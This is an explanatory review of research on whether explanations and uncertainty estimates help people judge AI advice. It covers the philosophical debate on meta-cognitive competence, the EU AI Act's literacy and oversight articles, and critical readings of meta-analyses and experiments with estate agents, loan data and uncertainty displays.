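# How to test whether explanations and uncertainty estimates make people better at judging AI advice

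## The claim to be tested

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show a person why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model generally turns inputs into outputs. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) methods estimate how likely an output is to be wrong. Researchers and regulators often recommend both as aids to judgement. They expect a doctor or loan officer who sees an explanation or an uncertainty estimate next to the AI's advice to notice more easily when the advice is wrong, and to know better how far to trust the system and their own judgement. This is a prediction about how people behave, so showing that an explanation is faithful to the model, or that an estimate is accurate on average, does not confirm it.

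*Knowing (Not) to Know*, an experimental study of explanations and self-knowledge, gives the example of a loan officer who uses an AI system that predicts creditworthiness. Suppose her screen shows an application with the advice "decline" beside it. Under the advice, a bar chart shows how much each item in the application pushed the prediction up or down. The applicant's income helped him, and being a new client hurt him a good deal. The chart is a local explanation, because it concerns this one prediction. A global explanation would plot how the prediction changes with income, or with the length of the client relationship, across all applications, and the officer might study it once before starting work. The screen might also show an uncertainty estimate, such as a 65 per cent chance that "decline" is right. The chart and the estimate are meant to help her judge the advice.

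The remaining doubt of 35 per cent can have two sources. *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty inherent in the process that generates the data (aleatoric) from uncertainty that arises because more than one model fits the data (epistemic), and says that methods for estimating either reliably remain fairly underdeveloped. The loan officer faces aleatoric uncertainty if two applicants with identical records can turn out differently, and further study of those records won't show her which one will repay. The uncertainty is epistemic if the bank has lent to few people like this applicant, so that several models that fit the past equally well may disagree about him. In that case, her own experience may supply information missing from the training data.

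An estimate for one case also differs from a score for the whole system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue for showing users reliability scores such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. They draw on experiments in which such scores helped people adjust their reliance. The officer can use such a score to decide how much to rely on the system over a year. But the score is the same for every applicant, so it cannot help her tell a wrong "decline" from a right one.

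### Monitoring and control

In 1990, the psychologists Nelson and Narens proposed a model that divides thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the task, as when the officer reads the application, recalls similar clients and weighs income against debt. At the meta level, she tracks how that work is going. Monitoring brings information from the object level to the meta level and gives her a sense of confidence or doubt. She then directs the work at the object level through control, for example by deciding to stop, read the file again, ask a colleague or leave the case to the AI.

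The officer has no direct access to the right answer, so her monitoring relies on cues such as how easily she reached a judgement, how familiar the case feels, or whether something in it surprised her. *Knowing (Not) to Know* uses this idea to describe how an explanation could help. The officer learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is new, which she had thought unimportant, and begins to doubt her own assessments of new applicants. This doubt is useful if those assessments were poor. But if the AI has picked up a spurious correlation, she has lost confidence for no good reason and will rely on the AI too much.

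Jussupow, in *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, points out that people who work with AI have to monitor their own thinking and also assess the accuracy of the AI's results. Meta-cognitive competence is the ability to do both, which means noticing likely errors and acting on what one notices. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system and judge its outputs, including outputs unlike any the person has seen before. The two overlap, but a person can have one without the other. For example, the officer may learn in a course that models do badly on unusual applicants, yet fail to ask, when she is busy, whether the applicant in front of her is unusual.

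### The exchange in *Philosophy & Technology*

The question in its present form comes from three papers published in one journal in 2025. The first, *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), argues that AI decision support can reduce people's autonomy, meaning their capacity to govern their own actions within a field of skill. Much of the argument concerns signs of failure. Radiologists learn the known ways in which an MRI scan goes wrong, so they pause the scan when they see that a patient has not held his breath. Pilots learn what each warning light means. AI systems also fail in patterns, for instance on inputs unlike their training data, but in most set-ups the user cannot see when an input is one of those. She has only general claims about reliability to go on, so she does not become doubtful and carries on intuitively when she ought to stop and think. The paper adds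 that her own skill may fade over time as the AI does more of the work.

The authors consider XAI and UQ as remedies and find both inadequate for now. Against UQ, they cite adversarial examples, which are minimally altered inputs that lead a model to give a wildly wrong output with high confidence. They read the existing experiments on explanations as showing little or no benefit to users, though they limit that verdict to current techniques. They put more hope in redesigned roles for the AI, in training, and in what they call defeaters, which are pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt the system or to reach a different conclusion. One of their examples is a warning that an input is an outlier relative to the training set. Such a warning is in effect an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so their position is closer to a defence of UQ than it first appears. They also grant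 that defeaters still lack empirical evidence.

Sass answered in *Meta-cognitive competence and AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). This paragraph relies on the description of that paper by its opponents, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*. By their account, Sass proposes adding explainable AI (XAI) and uncertainty quantification (UQ) specifically to help users assess the different types of uncertainty in an output, combining these tools with professional training, and testing them empirically in each domain. Users would then know better when to reflect critically on an output and when they can trust it. Sass also suggests ensemble modelling, which runs several models on the same case so that users can see where they disagree.

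In their reply, Buijsman and colleagues accept that both tools can be part of the solution once domain-specific evaluations have validated them. They object that literacy and tools put too much of the burden on users and too little on the people who design the work. They argue that even a well-calibrated warning may do little for someone whose attention has drifted or whose employer rewards quick decisions. They suggest using uncertainty as a filter instead, so that the AI decides low-uncertainty cases alone and people see only those with moderate or high uncertainty. This reduces the burden on users but makes a bad estimate more harmful, because no person would see a confident error of the kind that the first article's adversarial examples illustrate.

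Neither side has settled the matter with data. The reply supports its worry about attention with analogies, chiefly to drivers of self-driving cars who stop watching the road, and it calls the effect of uncertainty warnings an open question. The two sides therefore disagree largely about empirical questions, namely whether a trained person with a good tool catches errors she would otherwise have missed, and whether she still does so under ordinary working conditions. Both sides ask for the same kind of evidence.

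### From the tool to the decision

"XAI and UQ support meta-cognitive competence" is too coarse a statement to test in one go. Between the display and a better decision lie several steps, and a failure at any of them is enough to produce a null result. For the loan officer the chain runs like this:

1. The tool carries information about errors. The estimate must be lower, or the chart must look different, on applications where the AI's advice is wrong than on those where it is right. This can be checked without any users.
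2. The officer notices the information. A correct estimate in small grey type may have no effect on anyone.
3. Her judgement changes, and selectively: she comes to doubt wrong advice more than right advice. If she merely grows warier of everything, the link has failed.
4. The decision improves. She may doubt the advice and let it stand all the same, or override it and make a different mistake.
5. The improvement survives when the tool is gone, or when the bank buys another AI.

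The fourth link can fail for reasons unrelated to the display. The first article by Buijsman and colleagues describes NarxCare, a system that scores patients for possible opioid addiction from their medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor may know that purchases for a pet explain a patient's score. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so the doctor's better judgement may not lead to a better decision.

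An invented example shows how much of a tool's benefit can be lost between its flags and the officer's decisions. Suppose the AI advises on 100 applications and is wrong on 20, and the officer follows its advice wherever the tool raises no flag. The tool flags 12 of the 20 wrong outputs (60 per cent) and 16 of the 80 right ones (20 per cent), so its flags do carry information about which outputs are wrong. The officer looks closely at 9 of the 12 and at 12 of the 16, then overturns 6 pieces of wrong advice and 5 pieces of right advice. Because each decision is yes or no, she has corrected six errors and made five new ones, and accuracy has risen from 80 to 81 per cent. A study that counted only wrong advice rejected would report the six errors caught and miss the five new ones. A study that measured only final accuracy would need a great many cases to detect any effect, and would not show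 whether to improve the model, the screen layout or the training.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that explanations and uncertainty estimates "work" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that people make better decisions while using them. A stronger claim is that people's confidence comes to match how often they are right (calibration) and is higher when they are right than when they are wrong (metacognitive sensitivity). The strongest claim is that people gain a lasting skill, which they keep after the tools are removed and can apply to an AI system they have never used.

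People can make better decisions without becoming better at knowing when they are wrong. Suppose the officer follows a house rule and sends every case with an estimate below 70 per cent to a senior colleague. The bank's decisions may well improve, even if she is no better at telling when she herself is wrong. Help from the AI doesn't guarantee this self-knowledge either. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports a gap between how well people perform when working with AI and how well they think they perform.

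Better self-knowledge also does not establish a lasting skill. In the first study in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German real estate professionals were each given four apartments. For each one, they could predict the listing price themselves or hand the prediction irrevocably to an AI, whose answer they would see only at the end. A randomly chosen group first received a global explanation of how the AI priced apartments. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10 per cent of the actual listing price. Agents without the explanation expected to be right 54.2 per cent of the time and were right 10.8 per cent of the time. Those with it expected 43.7 per cent and achieved 14.4 per cent. The explanation significantly reduced confidence but did not significantly change accuracy. Agents who saw it also delegated more cases (54 against 41 per cent), and the average error across all cases, delegated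 or not, fell from about €335,000 to about €184,000.

To test whether the agents had learned to price apartments, the researchers made each agent decide whether to keep or hand over one apartment before seeing any of its details. An agent cannot hand over the hard cases if she does not know which they are, so any improvement on the apartments she kept this way would have to come from better pricing. The explanation made no detectable difference on these apartments. Because this result rests on fewer than eighty predictions in a session of about twelve minutes, it is only weak evidence that explanations teach nothing, and it is no evidence that they do teach.

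Another limitation of the study, which matters for the exchange between Sass and Sass's critics, is that the agents never saw the AI's prediction before choosing, so they could not look for errors in it. They became better judges of themselves, mostly by becoming less overconfident. The AI alone would still have been more accurate than they were, with an average error of about €114,000. In the long run, AI assistance could even make people worse judges of themselves. In *Human Metacognition in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schneider (2025) proposes to test whether it weakens people's monitoring in later decisions made without AI.

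### What the EU AI Act asks

European law is already based on some version of these claims. The original 2024 wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers (who develop AI systems) and deployers (who use them at work) to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and softened this requirement. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organisations must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence.

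Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that score loan applicants. Under the 2024 text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, reports a 16-month delay, to December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. It reports a 12-month delay, to August 2028, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

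Article 14 thus depends on the modest claim, that people catch errors while the system and its tools are in front of them. Article 4 is closer to the strongest claim, since employees are supposed to carry literacy from one system to the next. Neither article specifies a test of whether people catch more errors. A bank that sends its loan officers on a course has taken a measure to support AI literacy, whether or not they then catch a wrong "decline" recommendation.

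## What experiments on explanations have found

Most experiments on explanations test the weakest of the three claims, that people decide better while they can see the explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 such studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups did a classification task with and without explanations, and every answer was either right or wrong.

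Haag puts results from different tasks on one scale using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If the accuracy of a bank's loan officers typically differs from their average by about 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means five more correct decisions in a hundred, and an effect of 0.1 means one more.

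People who received AI advice with an explanation did much better than people who had no AI (an effect size of 0.52, with 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice without an explanation (0.09, with 7,706 participants). At the invented bank, the first difference is about five extra right decisions in a hundred, and the second is about one.

| Comparison in Haag's meta-analysis | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
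|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same, example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

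Even the small gain over advice alone may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, the danger that poor randomisation, late exclusion of participants or selective reporting had distorted its result. The gain was smaller in better studies, and in those with a low risk it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Haag graded leniently, since a study without a published analysis plan could still count as low-risk if it had no other weakness.

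Feature attributions include the loan officer's bar chart, example-based explanations show similar past cases, and counterfactuals show what would have to change for the AI to give another answer. The effects of these three kinds of explanation do not differ significantly from each other, although only the effect of feature attributions has an interval that excludes zero.

A small average could hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag leans towards this reading and suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task. The studies' results do vary, which gives this reading some support, but five unusual results account for most of the variation. Without them, the effect is 0.10 and the remaining results agree fairly well. Some of the groups without explanations also saw a confidence score next to the advice, so those studies compared explanations with a simple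 form of UQ.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

The gain of 0.52 may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. Suppose the loan officer is right on 60 per cent of applications when she works alone, and the bank gives her an AI that is right on 75 per cent. If she accepts every recommendation, she will also be right on 75 per cent, even if the bars in the chart have random lengths. Researchers who compared her only with officers who had no AI would wrongly attribute the 15-point gain to the chart. To measure the chart's effect, they need a group that gets the same advice without it.

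An earlier and broader meta-analysis also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the advice itself rather than from explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and AI did separately and together. People with AI, with or without explanations, outperformed people without it by an effect size of 0.64, though the true figure may be lower because the researchers found signs of publication bias in this comparison. On average, people and AI did not achieve complementary performance, since together they did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.23.

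The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI again 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement.

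Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may wish to study these features less. The analysis is a weak basis for that advice because it compares effects from conditions with explanations to effects from conditions without them, across experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI. Haag's comparison of groups within the same study is a better test of what an explanation adds, and its result is more precise but little more encouraging.

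### Whether feedback changes the result

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason for the poor results. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants had little chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session with a median of 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the right answer after a case.

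Feedback could matter because an explanation doesn't include instructions for judging it. Suppose the AI tends to be wrong when its chart gives most of the weight to the applicant being new. A loan officer could discover this over several dozen applications if she learned how each loan turned out, but not from the charts alone.

The reanalysis fits this idea. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The loss of 0.31 doesn't show that explanations did harm, because the comparison is with the better of the two alone, not with people who received the same advice without explanations.

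This evidence is suggestive at best. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the reanalysis compares different experiments. The results with both explanations and feedback come from no more than five papers, which may have had something else in common. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not check unrecorded features. Only three of the ten papers with feedback tracked performance from case to case, so these papers provide little direct evidence that people were learning. Berger and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that explanations help "only when humans can learn to verify the AI's reliability through feedback". An experiment that varied feedback and explanations independently could test that claim.

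### Estate agents, loans and SHAP plots

These meta-analyses measure task performance, so they cannot show whether explanations make people better judges of themselves. The closest test of that is *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which includes the experiment with 149 German real estate professionals and a second study with finance and insurance professionals. Both studies used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which splits the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction into contributions from each input. A SHAP dependence plot shows one input's contributions across many cases, for example how the predicted price rises with living space.

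Every estate agent first saw three example apartments with the AI's price predictions, but not the actual prices. Agents in the explanation group also saw a dependence plot for each of the eight apartment features and the SHAP values for the three examples. All agents then estimated how often they would be right and how often the AI would be right. Next, they decided for each of four apartments whether to delegate the pricing to the AI. Finally, they priced all four themselves, including those they had delegated. Delegating therefore saved no work, and the researchers could measure each agent's own accuracy on every apartment.

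For the second study, in April 2025, the researchers recruited 200 people and analysed 152 after removing inattentive participants. This excluded 24% of the sample, and Haag treats the exclusion of more than 10% as a possible source of bias. Each person considered 30 real loans between private individuals and predicted whether the borrower had repaid. The researchers told participants that half of the borrowers had defaulted. This time participants also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI for every loan.

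| Result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agents: overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Estate agents: cases delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Finance professionals: overconfidence | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Finance professionals: cases delegated | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Finance professionals: right predictions, with delegation | 63.2% | 66.0% |

In both studies, overconfidence fell and people delegated more. Overconfidence here means the average gap between how often people expected to be right and how often they were right. The studies covered two occupations with different tasks, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

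But the improvement in calibration is weaker evidence that the plots help than it seems, because both groups began overconfident and anything that lowered their confidence would have brought it closer to the truth. A simple warning that most people do badly at this task might have worked as well. Among the estate agents, lower confidence accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The same plots could make people who start out underconfident worse at judging themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary how overconfident people were at the start.

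The individual loans provide better evidence, because a general loss of confidence should affect easy and hard cases about equally. The researchers called a loan easy if at least 70 per cent of a separate group, working without AI, had predicted it correctly, and hard otherwise. That group was right only 46.2 per cent of the time on hard loans, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Explanations lowered average confidence from 67.5 to 61.0 per cent on hard loans, but only from 69.8 to 66.2 per cent on easy ones. When participants had to rate their confidence before seeing any details of the loan, it fell by about the same amount for easy and hard loans. This suggests that the larger drop on hard loans was a response to something in the loans themselves.

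The explanations slightly improved metacognitive sensitivity, but participants still had only a faint sense of which loans they were likely to misjudge. Their confidence was higher on easy loans than on hard ones by 2.3 points without explanations and 5.2 points with them. The earlier group's accuracy differed by 34 points between easy and hard loans. Participants also became more underconfident on the easy loans.

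### Better delegation and the detection of errors

The estate agents also did better with explanations when results were measured in euros. On apartments they kept, their average error was about €290,000 with explanations and €478,000 without. On apartments they delegated to the AI, its average error was about €92,000 with explanations and €130,000 without, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers conclude that the agents had become better at choosing which apartments to delegate.

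Part of the gain came from delegating more often to an AI that was much better at the task. If the group without explanations had delegated 54 per cent of its cases, and its average errors on delegated and other cases had stayed the same, its overall error would have fallen from about €335,000 to €290,000, which is roughly 30 per cent of the difference between the groups. The rest must have come from better choices or from chance differences in the apartments each group was given.

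The agents who saw the plots may have chosen better because they learned one fact about the housing market. They delegated far more apartments in Munich and Berlin, by 37 and 31 percentage points. The plots showed that location, and Munich in particular, had a large and variable effect on the AI's predictions, and the researchers suggest that agents took this as a sign that these cities are hard to price. Mistakes in expensive cities also weigh heavily in an average measured in euros, so an agent who learned only this could do much better without any general improvement in knowing her own limits.

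Even with explanations, the agents and the AI together had an average error about €70,000 higher per apartment than the AI alone. Assigning each apartment to whichever partner would price it better would have reduced the average error to about €92,000, below the AI's €114,000. The agents could therefore price some apartments better than the AI, but they priced too many others themselves. Telling the agents to delegate every apartment would have worked better than showing them the explanation plots.

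Participants delegated without seeing the AI's answer, so neither study measured whether people can catch wrong advice, as a bank might rely on its officers to do. The studies also found little sign that people came to understand the AI better. Estate agents who had seen the plots were no better at guessing what price the AI would predict. The plots did not significantly change how often people expected the AI to be right in either study. In the loan study, confidence in the AI fell by about 2.4 points on both easy and hard loans. The researchers had sorted the loans by how hard they were for people, so this does not show whether participants could tell which loans were hard for the AI.

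### What the mediation analysis must assume

The researchers also argue that people delegated better because their confidence had become more accurate. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the explanations' effect came through better calibration. Among the estate agents, they attribute about 23 per cent of the increase in delegation to better calibration, and about 38 per cent of the fall in error on the apartments that agents did not delegate. The interval for the second figure is 21 to 133 per cent.

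The researchers chose at random which agents saw the plots, but not which agents became less overconfident. A cautious person may report low confidence and also prefer to delegate, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore use instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in calibration produced by the random assignment. In its simplest form, the method requires that the plots affected delegation only through calibration.

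The plots probably did not affect delegation only through calibration, because they also raised trust in the AI by almost one point on a seven-point scale. A separate analysis attributes 31 per cent of the increase in delegation to this rise in trust. When the plots can affect delegation in more than one way, a single random assignment cannot show how much each contributed without a further assumption, for instance that no unmeasured trait influences both calibration and delegation.

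In the first study, the researchers measured calibration by subtracting the share of apartments an agent priced correctly from the share she expected to price correctly. This adds to the problem because bad pricing increases both the calibration gap and the pricing error that the gap is supposed to explain. In the loan study, they avoided this overlap by using confidence in each loan instead. They attributed about 104 per cent of the increase in delegation to it; the figure exceeds 100 because the rest of the estimated effect was a slight decrease. The loan study is stronger on this point, but the researchers did not randomly change participants' confidence there either.

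The explanation for the drop in confidence is also tentative. In the loan study, confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach was unlike their own. This fits the idea that people begin to doubt themselves when they see that its approach differs from theirs. But the researchers asked about this after participants had seen the plots, then compared each subgroup with everyone who had seen no plots. The people who found the AI's approach unlike their own may have been less confident from the start.

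### When people see the advice

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied the more usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's answer and decide whether to follow it. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They could revise their first judgement after seeing the AI's recommendation, and about half of them also saw a SHAP explanation for each recommendation. Participants got no feedback on how well they were doing.

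The AI was originally right 98 per cent of the time, which left few mistakes to study. The researchers altered some of its input data until its recommendations were right only half the time, the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. Over the twelve cars, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

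Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations have opposing effects. An explanation makes the AI seem more transparent, which may help people spot bad advice. But people who find the AI transparent also tend to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers. The link with responsibility is plausible because a loan officer who feels that the decision belongs to the system has less reason to check it.

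The experiment supports only the first step of this account, that the explanation affects how transparent the AI seems. The evidence for the later steps comes from comparing participants whose attitudes happened to differ. The researchers asked about those attitudes after the task, so participants who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify doing so. The supposed benefit of transparency also depends on statistical adjustment. Participants who found the AI more transparent gave up slightly more correct answers, and the relationship becomes negative only when trust and responsibility are held constant. Trust and perceived transparency were closely related in this sample, which makes their effects hard to separate.

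The simplest comparison shows little difference between people who saw explanations and people who did not. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was 0.105. In a sample of 200, chance would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. The correlation between seeing explanations and making useful corrections was 0.039. The experiment offers weak evidence that explanations led people to give up correct answers, and no evidence that they helped people resist wrong advice.

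Other experiments have also had mixed results. Cecil and colleagues (2024), cited in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) in which explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. Participants revised their thinking only when explanations of single predictions confirmed what they already believed. In the loan study, by contrast, confidence changed mainly when the AI's approach seemed to conflict with people's own, possibly because participants had studied the AI's overall logic, which may make it easier to notice something they had overlooked.

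A SHAP chart leaves the reader to work out whether the recommendation is wrong. Other explanations can address that question directly. Rieger and colleagues (2025), cited by Berger and colleagues, explained the AI's weaknesses to people working on a dynamic control task, and joint human-AI performance improved.

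## What experiments on uncertainty displays have found

An uncertainty estimate directly indicates how likely the advice is to be wrong. Without one, the loan officer has to infer this from the bars of a chart. Experiments suggest that people can make good use of the estimate when it shows lower confidence in wrong advice than in correct advice. There is much less evidence that the form of the display matters, or that explaining the estimate helps further.

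### A small gain in 2023

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* that earlier results conflicted because the uncertainty estimates varied in quality. Some researchers had made up the AI's confidence, and others had shown a model's probabilities without checking them. This may also be one reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing the AI's confidence.

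In the first of two experiments, 445 people answered questions with two possible answers about individuals described in census, credit or student records, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its estimated probability. Everyone learned after each of the 40 cases whether they had been right.

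Showing the AI's prediction alone raised accuracy a great deal. Adding the uncertainty estimate produced a smaller gain, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty if the estimate had no effect (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy most closely in the group that saw the estimate. Marusich and colleagues call this calibration, but they measured how steeply accuracy rose with confidence, which is closer to metacognitive sensitivity. Participants could produce this result without getting better at recognizing their own mistakes, by reporting high confidence when the AI's probability was high and low confidence when it was low.

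A bank also couldn't obtain estimates like these. The researchers ran the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and chose the best method using the right answers, which aren't available for a loan that has yet to be repaid. They checked the result case by case, but when there are only two possible answers, a wrong prediction almost always scores badly on their measure, whatever number participants see.

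Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty estimate did better than the AI predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Everyone else would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Marusich and colleagues think this was because people and the AI had exactly the same information. People may contribute more when they know something the AI doesn't, as a loan officer who has met the applicant might.

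### How much the quality of the estimate matters

An AI that is right on 66 per cent of cases and displays "66 per cent" on every one is perfectly calibrated, but that figure, like an overall reliability score, does not help people tell which advice is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore varied the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

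The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer and rating. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AI assistants, with 21 to 23 people per assistant.

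| Assistant | AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| C | 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| E | 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the four equally accurate assistants, people did better the more sensitive the AI's confidence was (p < 0.001 for the trend). They were also more likely to achieve complementary performance with the more sensitive assistants.

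The last column comes from a formula by Li and Steyvers, applied here to a person who is right on 55 per cent of trials. The ideal user knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. She accepts its answer whenever that figure is higher than her own chance of being right, and otherwise keeps her own. Her accuracy is then:

*her own accuracy × the share of trials on which she keeps her answer + the share of trials on which she takes the AI's answer and it is right*

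Participants came within four points of this ideal. They could slightly exceed it, because the calculation assumes that the user is equally unsure on every trial, but people have some idea which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

The formula also explains how assistant E could be as useful as assistant D despite being wrong more often. If E's confidence revealed all its errors, a user could accept its 55 right answers in a hundred and answer the other 45 herself. If she got 57 per cent of those right, she would add 26 right answers, bringing her overall accuracy to 81 per cent. People who had assistant E did significantly better than those who had A, B or C, even though all three were more accurate than E.

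The experiment had enough people per assistant to establish the overall trend, but too few to establish the size of each step. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the 11-point gap between A and D could plausibly be from 6 to 16 points, and the 2-point gap between A and B could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. So it is unclear whether a bank would gain anything by improving its AI's AUC from 0.50 to 0.76.

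No group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the experiment does not directly test whether displaying confidence helps. Assistant A is the closest to a control, because its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. The 11-point gain is the difference between having a nearly perfect confidence signal and having an uninformative one.

The assistants were also artificial, because the researchers set their accuracy and sensitivity separately. Few real systems are wrong a third of the time yet almost always less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 variants of older open language models, such as Llama-2, on a reading-comprehension test. Accuracy and AUC, a measure of sensitivity, correlated at 0.84, so a buyer would seldom have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity.

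The dot task made it unusually easy to learn what the AI's confidence meant, because participants saw the right answer within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays. The AI's confidence also already indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, so participants only had to notice it and act on it. The higher accuracy supports the weakest of the three claims, that people decide better while they can see the display.

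### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

Explaining the reasons behind a percentage might help people more than the percentage alone. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and an AI fact-checker built on a language model. Each participant saw eight claims, for instance that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, along with the AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

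The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read an explanation of the uncertainty, which quoted passages that agreed or conflicted and described how each had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Another read an explanation of the verdict, which gave reasons for calling the claim true or false. The third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Because all three groups saw the percentage, the experiment tests the explanations, not the uncertainty display.

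| Result | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts (over-reliance) | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Used verdicts with high certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used verdicts with low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Right choices (calculated) | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

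The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. The three groups also had nearly identical results in the row for right choices, which includes every decision to use a right verdict or decline a wrong one. This measure can overstate accuracy, since someone who asks for more research has not necessarily spotted an error.

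People's confidence in their decisions did not differ significantly between the groups either, but it was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's stated certainty was high. They also used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty.

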